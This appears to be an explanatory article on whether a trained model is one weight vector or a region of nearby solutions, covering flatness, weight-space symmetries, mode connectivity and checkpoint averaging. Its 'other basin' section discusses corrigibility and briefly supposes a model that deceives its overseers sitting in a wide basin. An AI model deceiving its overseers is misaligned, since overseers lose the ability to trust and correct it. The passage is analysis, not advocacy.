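# Is a trained model a single weight vector or a region of nearby solutions?

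## What does it mean to call a model a point or a region?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on some body of data. Engineers store the resulting list of numbers in a file and call it "the model". But many slightly different lists would have worked about as well, and some very different ones would have worked identically. So it is not obvious whether a model's behaviour belongs to the exact list or to some larger set of lists around it. The question matters in practice because a safety test is run on one list, and rounding the numbers to save memory or training the model further produces another.

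### Weights, loss and training

A simple network has two weights, a and b. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, so it computes f(x) = a·b·x. With a = 2 and b = 3, an input of 5 gives 30. The sequence of operations is the network's architecture, and it stays fixed. Once every weight has a value, each input has exactly one output, so the weights determine a function. In a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The weights determine these probabilities, but a chatbot can still give different replies to the same question because the software around the network draws tokens at random according to the probabilities.

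The weight vector is the full list of weights in a fixed order. It is one point in a space with one dimension per weight. That space is a plane for the two-weight network and has about seven billion dimensions for a model such as Meta's LLaMA-2 7B.

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits given data. Suppose the data are a single example, input 1 with correct output 1. Half the squared error, a common loss, is then (ab − 1)²/2. A training step calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. From (1, 0.5), where the loss is 0.125, one step of size 0.1 leads to (1.025, 0.55), where the loss is about 0.095. Real training repeats this many thousands of times. A checkpoint is the weight vector saved at one moment during training. Fine-tuning starts from a checkpoint and trains the model further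 on new data, lowering a different loss in the same weight space.

In the two-weight network, the loss is zero along the curve ab = 1, which includes the points (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1). The point where training stops on this curve depends on where it started.

### Three answers

On the exact-vector answer, a model is its exact list of weights. Changing any weight by any amount produces a different model, which may behave differently, so earlier test results don't automatically apply to it. A file checksum distinguishes models in this way. This definition never groups models that behave differently, but it counts (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) as different models even though they give the same output for every input.

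Under the same-function answer, the model is the set of all weight vectors that compute the same function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, call two such vectors "observationally equivalent". A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every input, and Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) catalogue several in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*. One is swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections. Another is adding the same constant to all the scores that a network converts into probabilities, since the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

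Dong and Cheng (2026) defend this answer most directly in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*. They study networks with one hidden layer and argue that the natural object is the class of weight vectors related by symmetry. Any small movement of the weights then splits into a part along the class, which changes only how the weights describe the function, and a part across it, which changes the function. The same-function answer therefore has a consequence that seems odd, which is that moving the weights from (1, 1) to (1, 1.000001) makes a new model even though moving them all the way to (10, 0.1) does not.

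The listed symmetries do not always connect every vector that computes the same function. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the function. Dong and Cheng exclude such cases from their analysis, along with neurons that duplicate one another.

On the region answer, a model is a region of weight vectors that behave alike to within some tolerance, so a small change to the weights doesn't matter unless it takes them outside the region. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, report a similar pattern in models with seven to eight billion weights. They added random noise to the weights and measured scores on benchmarks for language, mathematics, coding and safety. The scores hardly changed until the noise reached a certain level, and then they collapsed. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B,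 and one safety benchmark, they found with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left the score intact when the change to each weight had a standard deviation of 0.01. They call such a region a basin.

### A region needs a measure and a threshold

Whether two models count as alike depends on what is being compared and how much difference is allowed. Chen and colleagues' benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong, and on that measure the landscape has a flat floor with steep sides. When they tested the same models on benchmarks based on the probabilities that the model assigns, the floor disappeared and the surface became smooth. Presumably a model's confidence in an answer can fall over some distance in weight space before the answer itself changes.

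A region can be wide in nearly all directions but very thin in a few. Chen and colleagues also searched for the most damaging direction, keeping the change the same size as the random noise, and found that a short move in that direction destroyed every capability they tested.

Whether a weight vector lies in a low-loss region also depends on which data is used to measure the loss. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. All three networks have low loss on the 1% sample, but only the one trained on all the data has low loss on the full set. Their cut-off for low loss was 0.1 on most tasks and 0.01 on an arithmetic task where losses run much lower. They call the choice arbitrary, though their results mostly held under other values.

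*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) gives a definition that makes all these choices explicit. It uses a trained weight vector, called the anchor, a cost function that assigns a number to every other weight vector, and a threshold. The neighbourhood is the set of all points that can be reached from the anchor along a straight line on which the cost stays below the threshold. Scherlis and Belrose consider two cost functions. A loss neighbourhood uses the average loss on a dataset with known correct answers. A KL neighbourhood uses the average KL divergence from the anchor's outputs, which requires inputs but no correct answers.

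KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities q lies from another set p. It is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all possible outputs, measured in nats, and is zero when the two sets agree everywhere. Requiring equal loss is much weaker than requiring small KL divergence, because the usual loss for a language model depends only on the probability given to the correct token. Suppose the anchor gives the correct token 0.7 and two wrong ones 0.2 and 0.1, while a neighbour gives the same three tokens 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Their losses are identical, at about 0.36, but their KL divergence is about 0.07 nats, seven times the threshold of 0.01 that Scherlis and Belrose apply to Pythia 31M, a small language model.

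Averaging weakens the loss condition further, because a neighbour that is worse at arithmetic and better at French can have the same overall loss as the anchor. A neighbour with lower loss than the anchor also satisfies the condition, however differently it behaves. The KL condition rules these cases out. By Pinsker's inequality, an average divergence below 0.01 nats keeps the probability of any output within about 0.07 of the anchor's, averaged over inputs, and the loss will then usually stay close too. However, a neighbour can satisfy both conditions if its behaviour changes only on inputs that are missing from the dataset.

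### Width depends on coordinates

Even with a fixed measure and threshold, the width of a region can differ between weight settings that compute the same function. The two-weight network has ab = 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so at both points it computes f(x) = x with zero loss. Raising b by 0.1 at (1, 1) makes the product 1.1 and the loss 0.1²/2, or 0.005. The same change at (10, 0.1) makes the product 2 and the loss 0.5, a hundred times as much. With a threshold of 0.005, b can therefore move by 0.1 at the first point but by only 0.01 at the second.

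Replacing loss with KL divergence does not remove the mismatch. If the network's output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the KL divergence from either point at input x = 1 is again (ab − 1)²/2.

Dinh and colleagues based a well-known objection on this fact. They challenged the idea, which goes back to a 1997 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, that networks at flat minima generalise better, meaning they do better on data not used in training. On this view, if the loss stays low for some distance around a solution, the solution is probably not overfitted. Dinh and colleagues considered networks of rectified units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. In such a network, one can multiply one layer's weights by any positive number α and divide the next layer's by α without changing the function. They applied this rescaling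 to the definitions of flatness in use at the time.

One definition of flatness was the volume of the connected low-loss region around the solution. Because of rescaling, this volume is infinite for every minimum of these networks in which no layer is entirely zero, so the definition makes all of them equally flat. In the two-weight network, for example, the points with loss below 0.005 fill a strip between the curves ab = 0.9 and ab = 1.1, which extends forever and has infinite area. Another definition was curvature. In the direction of b the curvature is a², which is 1 at the first point and 100 at the second, and rescaling can increase it without limit. Keskar and colleagues had proposed the highest loss within a fixed distance of the solution. That measure fails because rescaling can shrink one layer until setting it to zero is a move within that distance. At (10, 0.1), lowering b by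 0.1 produces a network that outputs 0 for every input.

So any minimum that generalises well has a sharp counterpart that generalises exactly as well. Dinh and colleagues add that changing the coordinates can also change a minimum's sharpness, without moving the minimum. If c = 10b, the point (10, 0.1) has new coordinates (10, 1), and increasing c by 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.005. In that direction, the sharp point is now as flat as (1, 1).

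This is a strong objection to flatness as an explanation of generalisation, since generalisation depends only on the function. Dinh and colleagues do not dispute that the flatter solutions found by ordinary training have tended to generalise better. Width is still real, because rounding, noise and training steps all act on the stored numbers, and how much damage they do depends on which of the equivalent lists is in the file.

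A striking demonstration comes from engineering. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, made copies of LLaMA-2 7B by rotating its internal representations and building the reverse rotation into neighbouring weights, so that at full precision the outputs stay the same. They then rounded the weights and the intermediate values to 4 bits. Across 100 random rotations, average accuracy on reasoning tasks differed by 13 points between the best copy and the worst. On the same-function answer those copies had been one model. The same rounding procedure turned them into models of quite different quality, so robustness to rounding was never a property of the function alone. (The rounding of intermediate values contributed to the gap, so it does not measure sensitivity to weight changes in isolation.)

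### Can a better ruler rescue flatness?

The replies to Dinh and colleagues mostly accept the examples but change how width is measured. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) deals with the relabelling. Every statement about width assumes a metric, a rule for how long a step is, which people tend to leave unstated. If c = 10b, then a step of 1 in c is a step of 0.1 in b, so the rule has to change along with the label. Once it does, the curvature at (10, 0.1) in the second weight's direction is 100 under either label. The relabelling problem came from failing to convert the metric. But (1, 1) computes the same function and still has curvature 1 in that direction. The paper leaves symmetries for later work, so it does not answer this half of the objection.

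One can handle symmetries by measuring each change relative to the size of the weight it alters. If b rises by 10% instead of by 0.1, the product becomes 1.1 at both points, with loss 0.005 at both. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019) proposed an early correction for the same purpose in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, and a later measure, adaptive sharpness, also uses relative changes. Fan and colleagues note that a region built from straight lines, as in Scherlis and Belrose's definition, can keep its volume under rescaling. In the two-weight case, a tenfold stretch in one direction and a tenfold squeeze in the other cancel out. This cancellation requires the two layers to have the same number of weights, which they often don't in real networks.

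In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) confirmed that adaptive sharpness is unaffected by rescaling, then tested whether it predicts generalisation in modern networks. Among 56 image-recognition transformers (the architecture that language models also use), its correlation with test error was near zero or negative. In several other settings, the sharper models did better on data unlike the training data. Sharpness correlated more strongly with training choices such as the learning rate than with generalisation.

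In *Hide & Seek*, Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) also attribute the missing correlation between sharpness and generalisation to how sharpness is measured. Transformers have more symmetries than simple rescaling, and adaptive sharpness corrects for only some of them. When they removed the remaining symmetries before measuring sharpness, they again found a strong correlation with generalisation, in both text and image models.

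Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, proves a related chain of theorems. If training has settled at a solution that fits its data exactly, and a small displacement from it does not grow, on average, over one further step, then flatness, measured as total curvature after removing the symmetries, is at most 2B/η, where B is the number of examples per step and η is the step size. Low curvature limits how much the output can change when the input changes slightly, which in turn limits error on new data if the training examples cover the range of possible inputs well enough. Miyagawa checked the curvature bound on a network with ten hidden units and 25 training examples, and it held in all 11 stable settings. Language models are much larger, train on a different loss, and do not fit their data exactly.

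Even with the symmetries removed, we still need a way to measure distance, and Miyagawa's definition takes a metric on the reduced space as given. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) favours one based on Fisher information, which measures how fast the output probabilities shift as the weights move and agrees with KL divergence for very small changes. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that in large networks this quantity assigns zero length to some directions, so it is not strictly a metric. That is inconvenient for a theory of optimisation, but it seems to suit the question of what a model is, because moving the weights in a zero-length direction does not, to a first approximation, change the outputs on the chosen inputs.

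Fan and colleagues found that, on the loss from a small sample of MNIST, networks trained on more data sit in much smaller regions than networks trained on the sample alone, yet generalise far better. Better coordinates seem unlikely to remove this difficulty, because the authors had already scaled their perturbations to the size of the network's filters, a usual precaution against rescaling effects. They interpret the result to mean that, for a given dataset, flat solutions generalise better than most sharp ones, but the best solutions are sharp and so rare that training seldom finds them. If so, flatness is at best a partial guide to generalisation. The region answer can still hold, because it concerns which changes a model tolerates and doesn't imply that models that tolerate more changes generalise better.

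### The other "basin"

In writing about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, "basin" often has a different meaning. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) describes "a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes". A corrigible system here is one that helps its overseers find and correct its mistakes. An ordinary agent would build successors that share its preferences, including any errors in them, but a corrigible agent that only partly understands what its overseers want can still work out that they would want it to understand better, and so it helps to improve that understanding. Many different starting points would then lead towards the same good outcome.

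The points in that picture are preferences, and the movement comes from systems and engineers redesigning one another. A basin around a trained weight vector is a set of weights over which some measure stays nearly constant. It has no comparable pull, and it can preserve bad conduct as readily as good. A model that deceives its overseers could sit in a basin as wide as a well-behaved model's. Scherlis and Belrose use "basin" differently, to mean all the weight vectors from which training would lead to a given low-loss region. That does involve attraction, but towards low loss, and how good that is depends on the data and the objective.

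*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* criticizes Christiano's claim by comparing the process to designing a cargo ship by testing it on a lake. The builders can fix every leak they find and still know little about how the hull will fare in an ocean storm ten years later. Similarly, developers would fix the faults their tests reveal until they could see no more, while a system that wanted to help could only guess how its goals would hold up in new conditions. Measuring how loss varies around a weight vector would not settle this argument.

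## Do separately trained models lie in one connected region?

Knowing how far one trained weight vector can move before some measure changes does not show where a second network would end up after training on the same task from different random starting weights. If we define a model as a region and every such run ended in one connected low-loss region, all the resulting networks would count as a single model, however differently they behaved on particular inputs. The definition could distinguish the runs if each ended in its own region.

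### Straight lines and curves

The simplest test is to interpolate between two networks' weights and measure the error along the line. When the networks were trained independently, the error usually rises between them. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, ran this test on pairs of image classifiers trained from different random starts. One pair used VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each network misclassified about 7% of the test photographs, but the network at the midpoint misclassified 90%, the same as random guessing.

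They then searched for a path between the two networks along which the loss stays low. Their path has two straight segments that meet at a third weight vector, the bend, which starts at the midpoint between the networks. Each step of the search calculates the loss at a random point on the path and adjusts the bend to lower it, while the two trained networks stay fixed. The error never rose above 7.3% on the resulting path between the VGG-16 networks. A smooth curve shaped by one movable vector did slightly better, at 7.0%, and was only about one and a half times as long as the straight line. Researchers call the existence of such paths mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a trained solution.

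Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) independently found the same thing in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, using a method from molecular physics. They placed a chain of weight vectors between two networks, moved each vector at right angles to the chain to reduce its loss, and inserted more vectors wherever the loss still peaked. Along the paths between deep networks, test error rose by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They concluded that trained networks are perhaps best seen as "points on a single connected manifold of low loss".

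Whether two trained models lie in one connected region depends on how much loss we allow along the path between them. For one type of network on CIFAR-100, the average training loss was 0.010 at the two ends of the path and 0.081 at its peak. The peak is about eight times as high as the ends, but far below the 4.6 of an untrained network. The two models share a region if the threshold is 0.1, but these paths do not connect them if it is 0.05.

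Accuracy is an even looser measure. Garipov and colleagues describe a type of network in which one can shrink the weights towards zero so that all the output scores shrink by the same factor, which leaves the predicted labels unchanged. One can therefore connect two such networks by shrinking the first to zero and growing the second from there. Except at zero, every point on this path is at least as accurate as the worse of the two networks, even though the loss climbs steeply along it.

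Some pairs of trained networks are connected by a straight line of low loss. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) traces the discovery to Nagarajan and Kolter, who in 2019 found such lines between networks trained from the same initial weights. In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues extended the result to larger networks by having the runs share early training as well as initial weights. They trained one network for a while, copied it, and continued training the copies on the same data in different orders. The finished copies had almost no loss barrier between them. Copies fine-tuned from one finished model share far more training, and engineers often average their weights. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) lists shared early training as one of the two settings in which linear mode connectivity commonly appears; the other involves rearranging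 the neurons.

### Swapping two neurons

A small network shows why the order of neurons matters. It has one input, two hidden rectified units with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1), and one output. For an input of 3, the first unit gives 3 and the second gives 0, so the output is 3. For an input of −3, the first gives 0 and the second gives 3, which the output weight turns into −3. The network computes f(x) = x.

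Swapping the two units gives input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−1, 1). The function is the same, but the average of the two weight vectors is all zeros, and that network outputs 0 for every input. At a fraction λ of the way along the line between the two vectors, the input and output weights are both (s, −s) with s = 1 − 2λ, and the output is s²x. A quarter of the way along, the output is x/4. If the data are the inputs 1 and −1 and the correct output equals the input, half the mean squared error is 0 at both ends and 0.5 at the midpoint. The line therefore crosses a loss barrier of 0.5 even though the networks at its ends compute the same function, and swapping the units back removes the barrier.

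A curved path helps only partly in a network this small. To compute f(x) = x, one unit needs a positive input weight and the other a negative one. Any continuous path that swaps the two units must pass through a point where the first unit's input weight is zero. There the network outputs 0 for at least one of the two inputs, so the average loss is at least 0.25. For any loss threshold below 0.25, the two weight vectors lie in separate low-loss regions, although they compute the same function.

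One spare unit removes the barrier. If the network has a third unit with all its weights at zero, that unit's input weight can move to −1 without effect because its output weight is zero. Its output weight can then move to −1 while unit 2's output weight moves to zero, so that unit 3 replaces unit 2. Unit 2 now has no effect, so its input weight can move from −1 to 1. Unit 2 can then replace unit 1 in the same way, after which unit 1's input weight can move to −1 and unit 1 can replace unit 3. The network's output remains x throughout.

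Draxler and colleagues give the same argument for a network that computes a simple logical function, and they suggest that this spare capacity is why they found no substantial barriers in large networks. The barriers they measured shrank as the networks became wider and deeper, which fits this explanation. They also cite earlier work by Ballard and colleagues, in which a network with three hidden units had high barriers that disappeared when more units were added.

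Two training runs have almost no chance of putting the thousands of neurons in a real layer in the same order. Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that this causes the loss barriers on straight lines between trained networks, and that after a suitable reordering all the solutions found by ordinary training lie in a single, roughly convex low-loss region. A year later Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues supported the conjecture with Git Re-Basin, a family of methods that reorder one network's neurons to match another's. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) note in *BUMP* that the supporting results covered only networks with a particular kind of normalisation and 16 to 32 times the usual width, though later work extended them to other kinds of network.

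### The symmetries of a transformer

Besides reordering neurons, transformers have many other symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the output the same. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) describes a broad family of these symmetries.

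One of them is to rotate the residual stream. Multiplying every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation (or a reflection) cancels out if every matrix that reads from it is multiplied by the inverse. The network normalises the vector to a standard size between writing and reading, but this does not interfere with the rotation once the learned scaling factors have been moved into the neighbouring matrices. Normalisation also cancels any uniform change in the size of the stream. The rotated copies of LLaMA-2 in *SpinQuant* rely on the same rotation symmetry.

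An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so the order of the heads makes no difference. The weights inside each head can also change without affecting its output. The score x·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·yᵀ determines how much token x draws on token y, where W_Q is the query matrix and W_K is the key matrix. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with W_Q·M and W_K with W_K·(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ unchanged, and therefore the score. The value and output matrices, which determine what information the head passes on, can likewise be changed without changing their product.

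The units of the feed-forward network can change places, as in the two-unit example. Many recent models use a gated version that multiplies two branches together. In this version, one can also scale the numbers in the ungated branch by any non-zero amounts and undo the scaling in the next matrix.

Position encoding can remove much of this freedom. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, study rotary encoding, a common way to represent word order in current language models. It places a rotation between the query and key matrices, whose angle depends on the distance between the two tokens. The matrix M then cancels only if it commutes with all of these rotations. For a head of 128 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters in M from 16,384 to 128.

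### How matching methods work

Since a symmetry doesn't change the function a model computes, one can search the equivalent versions of model B for the one that best aligns with model A. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to do this.

Weight matching compares the models' weights without any data. It first takes the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream and uses an exact formula to find the rotation that brings B's matrices closest to A's. It then compares every head in A with every head in B, using the products W_Q·W_Kᵀ and their value-output counterparts because these do not depend on the choice of M. It chooses the pairing with the smallest total difference. It pairs feed-forward units by the similarity of their incoming and outgoing weights. Li and Shen's version also solves for the matrices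 inside each pair of heads and can repeat the steps, since each affects the others.

Learned matching starts from that result and improves it using the loss. Each step applies the current symmetries to B, picks a random point near the middle of the line between A and B, and measures the loss at that point on a batch of training data. It then adjusts the symmetries slightly to lower that loss, without changing the function that either model computes.

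Theus and colleagues tried both methods on two small language models with six layers. The loss barrier was 4.35 without alignment, 1.57 after weight matching and 0.41 after learned matching. For small image transformers on CIFAR-10, the barrier fell from 1.69 to 0.36 and then to zero. When they allowed reordering but not rotation in the residual stream, learned matching left a barrier of 1.58 for the language models and 0.45 for the image transformers. So neuron order, the subject of the original conjecture, explains only part of the barrier between transformers.

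Li and Shen transform both models instead of only B, and they sample points along the whole line. They keep the order of heads and units from weight matching and learn only the continuous changes, such as rotations. They prove that any pair of transformations has the same effect as a single one applied to B. Transforming both models therefore makes no new alignments possible, so its benefit must come from making the search easier.

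### Results for language models

Li and Shen's alignment removed most of the barrier between pairs of public language models. For each Pythia pair, EleutherAI trained one model on a text collection called the Pile and another of the same size on a version without duplicates. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a barrier of 0.18 raises perplexity by about a fifth. All figures are for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

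| Pair | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment | Perplexity at the two ends | Highest perplexity on the aligned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 | 71.3 and 64.7 | 82.5 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | 17.7 and 17.6 | 22.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13.2 and 13.0 | 15.7 |
| Hugging Face 1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 | 15.7 and 15.0 | 26.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | 10.8 and 11.6 | 51.8 |

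The barrier stays low for Pythia at 6.9 billion weights, so size alone does not prevent alignment. OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, is about as large, but perplexity on the path between its aligned models is more than four times as high as at the ends. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initial weights and the course of training all contribute to this difference. The two Hugging Face models trained on quite different text, one on the Pile and the other on educational web pages, and the barrier between them is higher than for the large Pythia pair but lower than for the OLMo pair.

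Even the Pythia barriers are larger than the usual definition suggests. On the aligned path between the 6.9B models, perplexity first drops from 13.2 to 9.7 a tenth of the way along, then climbs to 15.7 in the middle and falls to 9.8 near the far end. The barrier is 0.18 by the usual definition, which compares the peak with the two ends, but 0.48 when measured from the low point near the first model.

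Kiss and colleagues found a similar dip in error between image classifiers. They named it the "brief unexpected mid-interpolation peak", although it appears near the ends of the path between the networks. They aligned pairs of wide networks by weight matching and moved each network a tenth of the way towards its partner. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose consistently, by 0.18 percentage points on average. It did not rise when they moved each network equally far towards a random point at the same distance, so the gain depended on the direction of the other trained network. The gain grew to about 1.5 points after they deleted 95% of the weights.

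The dip in the Pythia models is much larger and probably has a second cause. Li and Shen trained their alignment on WikiText, whereas the models were trained on the Pile, so lowering the loss of the interpolated models would also adapt them to Wikipedia articles.

The aligned path is nearly flat in WikiText loss, but the interpolated models along it score much lower than the originals on benchmarks. On SciQ, a set of science questions, a Pythia-1B endpoint scores 83.9%, the unaligned interpolated model 35.5% and the aligned one 64.4%. On PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense where guessing would give 50%, the scores are 71.0%, 54.4% and 56.4%. Li and Shen acknowledge this gap and think that training the alignment further might narrow it.

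Tran and colleagues found cases where separately trained transformers had no low-barrier line between them, even after alignment. They replaced parts of a trained transformer with new random weights, retrained only those parts several times, aligned the results and interpolated between them. When they replaced only the first attention layer, the straight lines had almost no barrier. When they replaced the whole model, they found low-barrier lines only on small datasets, and none on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) or on three large text collections (WikiText-103, Enwik8 and One Billion Word). They conclude that linear mode connectivity "may fail in decoder-only models", the type that most chatbots use.

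This conflicts with Li and Shen's results less than it seems to. Tran and colleagues aligned their models by comparing weights, without using the loss of the interpolated models. Li and Shen's weight matching did no better. It lowered the barrier for Pythia-160M only from 6.28 to 6.04, and it raised the barrier for Pythia-1B from 4.60 to 4.75. A failed search also doesn't show that two models lie in separate regions. As Tran and colleagues point out, nobody has a complete list of the symmetries of a deep model, and even with one, we generally couldn't certify that an alignment is the best possible.

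### The effect of the optimiser

The optimiser, the rule that turns information about the loss into weight changes, can also influence where a run ends up. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW, the standard choice for large networks, with Muon, a newer alternative. When training settles, AdamW tends to limit the size of the largest single weight, while Muon limits how far any weight matrix can stretch a vector. The two can therefore reach different solutions to the same problem.

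For networks with one hidden layer, Zhang and colleagues prove that the zero-loss solutions within either optimiser's limit form a connected set if the layer is wide enough. For a network with only two hidden units, they construct a dataset on which the two optimisers' solutions fall into separate zero-loss regions, and every path between them reaches a loss of at least 0.5. These solutions differ by more than the order of their neurons, unlike those in the example with swapped units.

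Separately trained small language models were more connected. When two models were trained with the same optimiser and then aligned, the straight line between them had a loss barrier of 0.18 to 0.45 across five text datasets. Adding one trained bend to the path reduced the barrier to between 0.01 and 0.06. Loss also stayed low along a bent path from an AdamW model to a Muon model. It was 3.51 at one end and 3.48 at the other, and never exceeded 3.55 at the reported points. Along the same path, a measure of how evenly a weight matrix acts in different directions rose from 61 to 140, so a low-loss region can contain models whose weights have quite different structure.

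### Does the search find a region or build one?

Most of these paths come from a search that lowers the loss along the path itself. Arguably, this doesn't affect whether the two ends are connected, because the architecture and the data fix the loss at every point in weight space. If a single path stays below the threshold, its two ends lie in one low-loss region by definition, however the path was found.

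Other results also suggest that such regions are large. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) joined many independently trained networks through low-loss surfaces of several dimensions, where earlier work had found only single paths. *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) credits Nguyen with a proof that, under mild assumptions, the set of all weight vectors below any loss threshold is connected. *Model Merging* (2026) does not treat an earlier result of this kind, by Freeman and Bruna, as a general theorem for deep networks.

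The opposing argument is that the search creates the good models along the path. The bend in the path between the VGG-16 networks began as a network with 90% error, and the search trained it into a good one. Draxler and colleagues estimate that computing one of their paths takes about as much computation as training the network once. When Garipov and colleagues ran their search twice between the same two networks, the bends ended up 29.6 units apart, compared with 50 between the networks. On this view, a path mainly shows that good weight vectors are plentiful enough for training to reach one from many places, and reveals little about the two models at its ends. Some papers describe the work this way. *Paths and Ambient Spaces in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) proposes to "directly embed loss tunnels into the loss landscape", and *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* extends the search from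 paths to whole surfaces that satisfy an arbitrary constraint.

The first argument is correct about the definition, but the second matters more for deciding what a model is. If training can connect almost any two good networks, being in the same region is weak evidence that they are alike. Garipov and colleagues found that networks well along their curves already made usefully different predictions from the network at the start.

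Learned matching is harder to dismiss than a trained bend because it has far fewer free parameters. A bend adds a complete new set of weights, whereas the rotation of the residual stream and the matrices inside the heads add at most about 42 million parameters for Pythia-6.9B, or 0.6% of the number of weights in the model. Still, the drop in WikiText perplexity near the ends of the path suggests that this is enough to teach the interpolated models something new.

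Weight matching gives cleaner evidence because it never uses the loss, so it cannot have trained the models on the path. It removed the barrier between very wide image networks and about two-thirds of the barrier between Theus and colleagues' small language models. This suggests that separate training runs reach partly similar solutions. But weight matching barely lowered the barrier between the Pythia models, so the evidence for a shared region at that scale depends on paths that a search has optimised.

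Two models can have a low barrier on the straight line between them without having found the same solution. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) studies cases in which the two models' computations run almost independently inside the merged network. If the network in the earlier example had four hidden units, model A could use the first two and model B the last two, with all other weights at zero. At the midpoint, every weight in use is halved, so each pair of units contributes x/4 and the network outputs x/2. A later normalisation layer could restore the correct scale, even though the two models have no active units in common.

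## What does averaging the weights of several models show?

The average of two weight vectors is the midpoint of the straight line between them, so averaging tests whether two models share a low-loss region. Plain averaging involves no search that could have improved the result, unlike training a bend or learning an alignment. Separately trained networks usually fail this test. The VGG-16 pair, for example, had 90% error at the midpoint. Models that share most of their training usually pass, and some language model developers now release an average instead of the final weight vector from training.

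### Averaging checkpoints from one run

In 1992, Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky showed that the average of the points a noisy search passes through can be more accurate than the last point. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) describes how the idea entered deep learning. In 2018, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues introduced stochastic weight averaging, which takes the mean of several checkpoints from late in training. In 2022, Jean Kaddour proposed averaging a moving window of the most recent checkpoints. An exponential moving average instead gives older checkpoints less and less weight. Each time the run saves a checkpoint M, the old average A becomes αM + (1 − α)A, where α is fixed between 0 and 1.

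Each training step uses a small random sample of the data, so with a constant step size the weights keep moving around a low point in the loss instead of settling there. Engineers usually deal with this by annealing, which means shrinking the step size towards the end of training. Averaging checkpoints from the run has much the same effect. Suppose a run starts at θ₀, makes the updates u₁, u₂ and u₃, and saves a checkpoint after each. The mean of the three checkpoints is θ₀ + u₁ + ⅔u₂ + ⅓u₃, as if the second and third steps had been smaller. The match is only approximate, because smaller steps would have slightly changed the later updates. *WSM* (2025) uses this connection to replace annealing with averaging.

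Li, Ma and colleagues at ByteDance ran the most detailed large-scale tests in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), averaging checkpoints of models with up to 200 billion weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, averaging raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 54.3 to 61.6. They also split a smaller model's training run in two, gradually lowering the step size (annealing) in one copy and keeping it constant in the other. The average of the constant-step checkpoints beat the annealed model at first and roughly matched it later.

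Early in training, when the weights were still changing fast, averages of checkpoints 16 billion or more tokens apart scored below the unaveraged model. Averaging helped much less once annealing had brought the checkpoints close together. If every point in a region scored the same, an average would score the same too, so the seven-point gain on HumanEval means the constant-step checkpoints were not interchangeable on that measure.

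Several recent models use weight averaging. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released base model that is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints, spaced about 1.6 billion tokens apart. *MergeMix* (2026) averages the 16 best checkpoints for its final model. *Extra-Merge* (2026) gives checkpoints equal weight as its standard method because this produced a lower and steadier loss than exponential averaging. However, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tried many averages, found mixed gains and kept an unmerged checkpoint as its main base model.

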